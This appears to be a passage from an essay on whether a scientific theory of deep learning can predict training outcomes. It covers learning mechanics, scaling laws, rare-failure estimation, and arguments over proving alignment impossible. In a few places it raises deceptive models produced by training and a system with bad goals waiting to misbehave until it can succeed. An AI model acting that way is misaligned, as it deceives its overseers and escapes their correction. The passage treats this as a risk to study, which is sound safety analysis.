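Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are much more optimistic about prediction. They expect a theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, that predicts important properties of the training process and the finished network. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how parameters move during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. In their view, nothing about training is hidden, but it is difficult because its parts interact in complicated ways.

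They give five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of matrices, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Under certain starting conditions, theorists can calculate the whole course of its training.
2. Very large networks become simpler to describe. With infinitely many neurons in each layer, a theorist can follow the population of neurons and ignore each individual one. Depending on how its output is scaled, such a network either keeps its internal features almost unchanged or adapts them to the data.
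3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws for loss.
4. Settings that developers used to find by trial and error follow rules. With the right scaling of the initial parameters and the learning rate (the step size η in training), the best learning rate for a small model is close to the best one for a much wider model.
5. Different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

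The "edge of stability" is a good example of the third kind. The sharpness, s, measures how strongly the loss curves around the current parameters. If the loss is a simple bowl, L = sx²/2, one training step changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

When the sharpness s is above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the factor 1 − ηs is below −1, so x overshoots the bottom of the bowl by more at each step. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. One setting, chosen in advance, therefore lets researchers predict this property of a network with a vast number of parameters.

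Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Classical learning theory concentrated on such bounds, but real networks do far better than the bounds guarantee. A prediction that is close most of the time is usually more useful to an engineer than a guarantee that always holds but is very loose.

That preference also avoids two of the arguments against prediction. Rice's theorem is about deciding correctly for every program and irreducibility is about following every step of a computation, and learning mechanics attempts neither. The rules for learning rates are relevant to the first critical try, because a developer who transfers a setting from a small model to a large one is predicting at an untested scale. Unlike on the first critical try, though, a developer who gets the learning rate wrong wastes money and can try again.

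Simon and colleagues also respond to five objections, different from the arguments above, to the idea that a theory is possible or worth having. One is that researchers have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only recently supplied many of the phenomena to explain, that the field is much bigger than it was, and that major sciences usually take decades. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They agree that a theory of such models will take a long time, but point out that theories of individual parts already help developers. They tell people who want a theory of data instead that both are necessary. They also doubt that AI will work out the theory alone, and argue that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI.

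The remaining objection is that a theory of parameters is too detailed to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's goals and personality under psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics. Biology, the study of circuits inside the network, would connect the two. Learning mechanics could therefore succeed completely and still not give the probability that a pipeline instils a particular goal. Even within learning mechanics, nobody can yet calculate the exponents in the scaling laws from the data and the network's design, and Simon and colleagues note that most overall measurements do not seem to obey any simple law.

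### Average laws and rare failures

Scaling laws describe the average loss over a huge number of tokens, and this average can hide rare catastrophic failures. If a model produces a catastrophic token once in ten million, and each one adds 10 to the loss at that token, the average loss rises by one millionth, too little for anyone fitting a scaling law to notice.

But rare events can follow precise laws. An atom of uranium-235 has about a one-in-a-billion chance of decaying in any given year. Physicists know this rate well because trillions of atoms decay each year in a single gram. Researchers who estimate rare failures in language models, such as Jones and colleagues, look for a similar regularity. They have far fewer events to work with, and the chance of a failure depends on who is asking and why.

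Independence matters at least as much as the number of events. If 100 gas molecules move independently in a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half at once is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A real box holds vastly more molecules, so the law for the average is almost a guarantee, and engineers do not need a separate worst-case bound. Copies of an AI model do not average out in this way, because a request that makes one copy misbehave will probably make a million others misbehave too.

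Adversaries make averages even less useful. A model may fail very rarely on ordinary requests, but someone trying to misuse it will search for the requests that make it fail, so its average behaviour on ordinary requests is a poor measure of the risk. A system with bad goals could similarly wait to misbehave until it is likely to succeed.

Average-case laws would therefore be most useful for predicting what training produces, before any adversary exists inside the system. If a theory showed that a training pipeline yields a deceptive model in only one run out of a billion, developers could do much less to guard against one afterwards, but at one in twenty they would still have to plan for one.

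Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working. They expect it to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory. Requests designed by an attacker are also special cases, so the theory could well fail where safety depends on it most.

### What a proof of impossibility would be worth

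If one of the five arguments succeeded, that would be an important result. In *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, Jeffs (2023) imagines wartime physicists discovering that the first nuclear explosion would set the air on fire. He suggests that governments could then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. He asks whether researchers are putting enough effort into proving alignment impossible, since a clear proof would greatly strengthen the case for regulating AI companies.

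Among readers' objections to the essay was Yair Halberstadt's view that such a proof is unlikely to exist, because people could in principle create an aligned superintelligence by simulating the wisest and most moral humans at 10,000 times normal speed. Jeffs replied that the simulation might fail at higher speeds, as its growing power brought new temptations. The kind of proof discussed in the essay would show only that nobody can guarantee alignment at every level of ability.

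The reader Dweomite argued that a result like Turing's would be too weak to have the intended effect. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. Developers likewise need only one aligned AI. To show that the project is hopeless, a theorem would have to show that no aligned system can be proven aligned, and Dweomite knew of no result that strong for any problem. Developers might also go ahead without a proof if they were 99.9 percent sure that their system was aligned. Karl von Wendt, another reader, expected company heads to say that the theorem's assumptions did not apply to their systems.

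Companies could say this about every existing theorem, because each covers a class of systems and a developer can claim that its system falls outside that class. The theorems are still useful in practice. A regulator who knows Rice's theorem should not trust a company that offers an infallible test for every AI system. Gumbau Mezquita's result is a reason to require recertification after every change to a system, and the proposals of Melo and colleagues show what a developer could build to make certification possible.

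The ignition calculation was also persuasive because it dealt with a particular process, used inputs with known limits and gave a margin. A negative result about alignment could have the same form. It might show that a certain training method produces deceptive systems in most runs, or that enough oversight for a system of a certain ability would cost more than the system could earn. A government could act on either finding without settling whether alignment is possible in general.

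A negative estimate would depend on its assumptions as much as a positive one does. Perrin's estimate of a 40-tonne critical mass implied that a uranium bomb was impractical. It was right for natural uranium but did not apply to pure uranium-235, which Frisch and Peierls considered ten months later.
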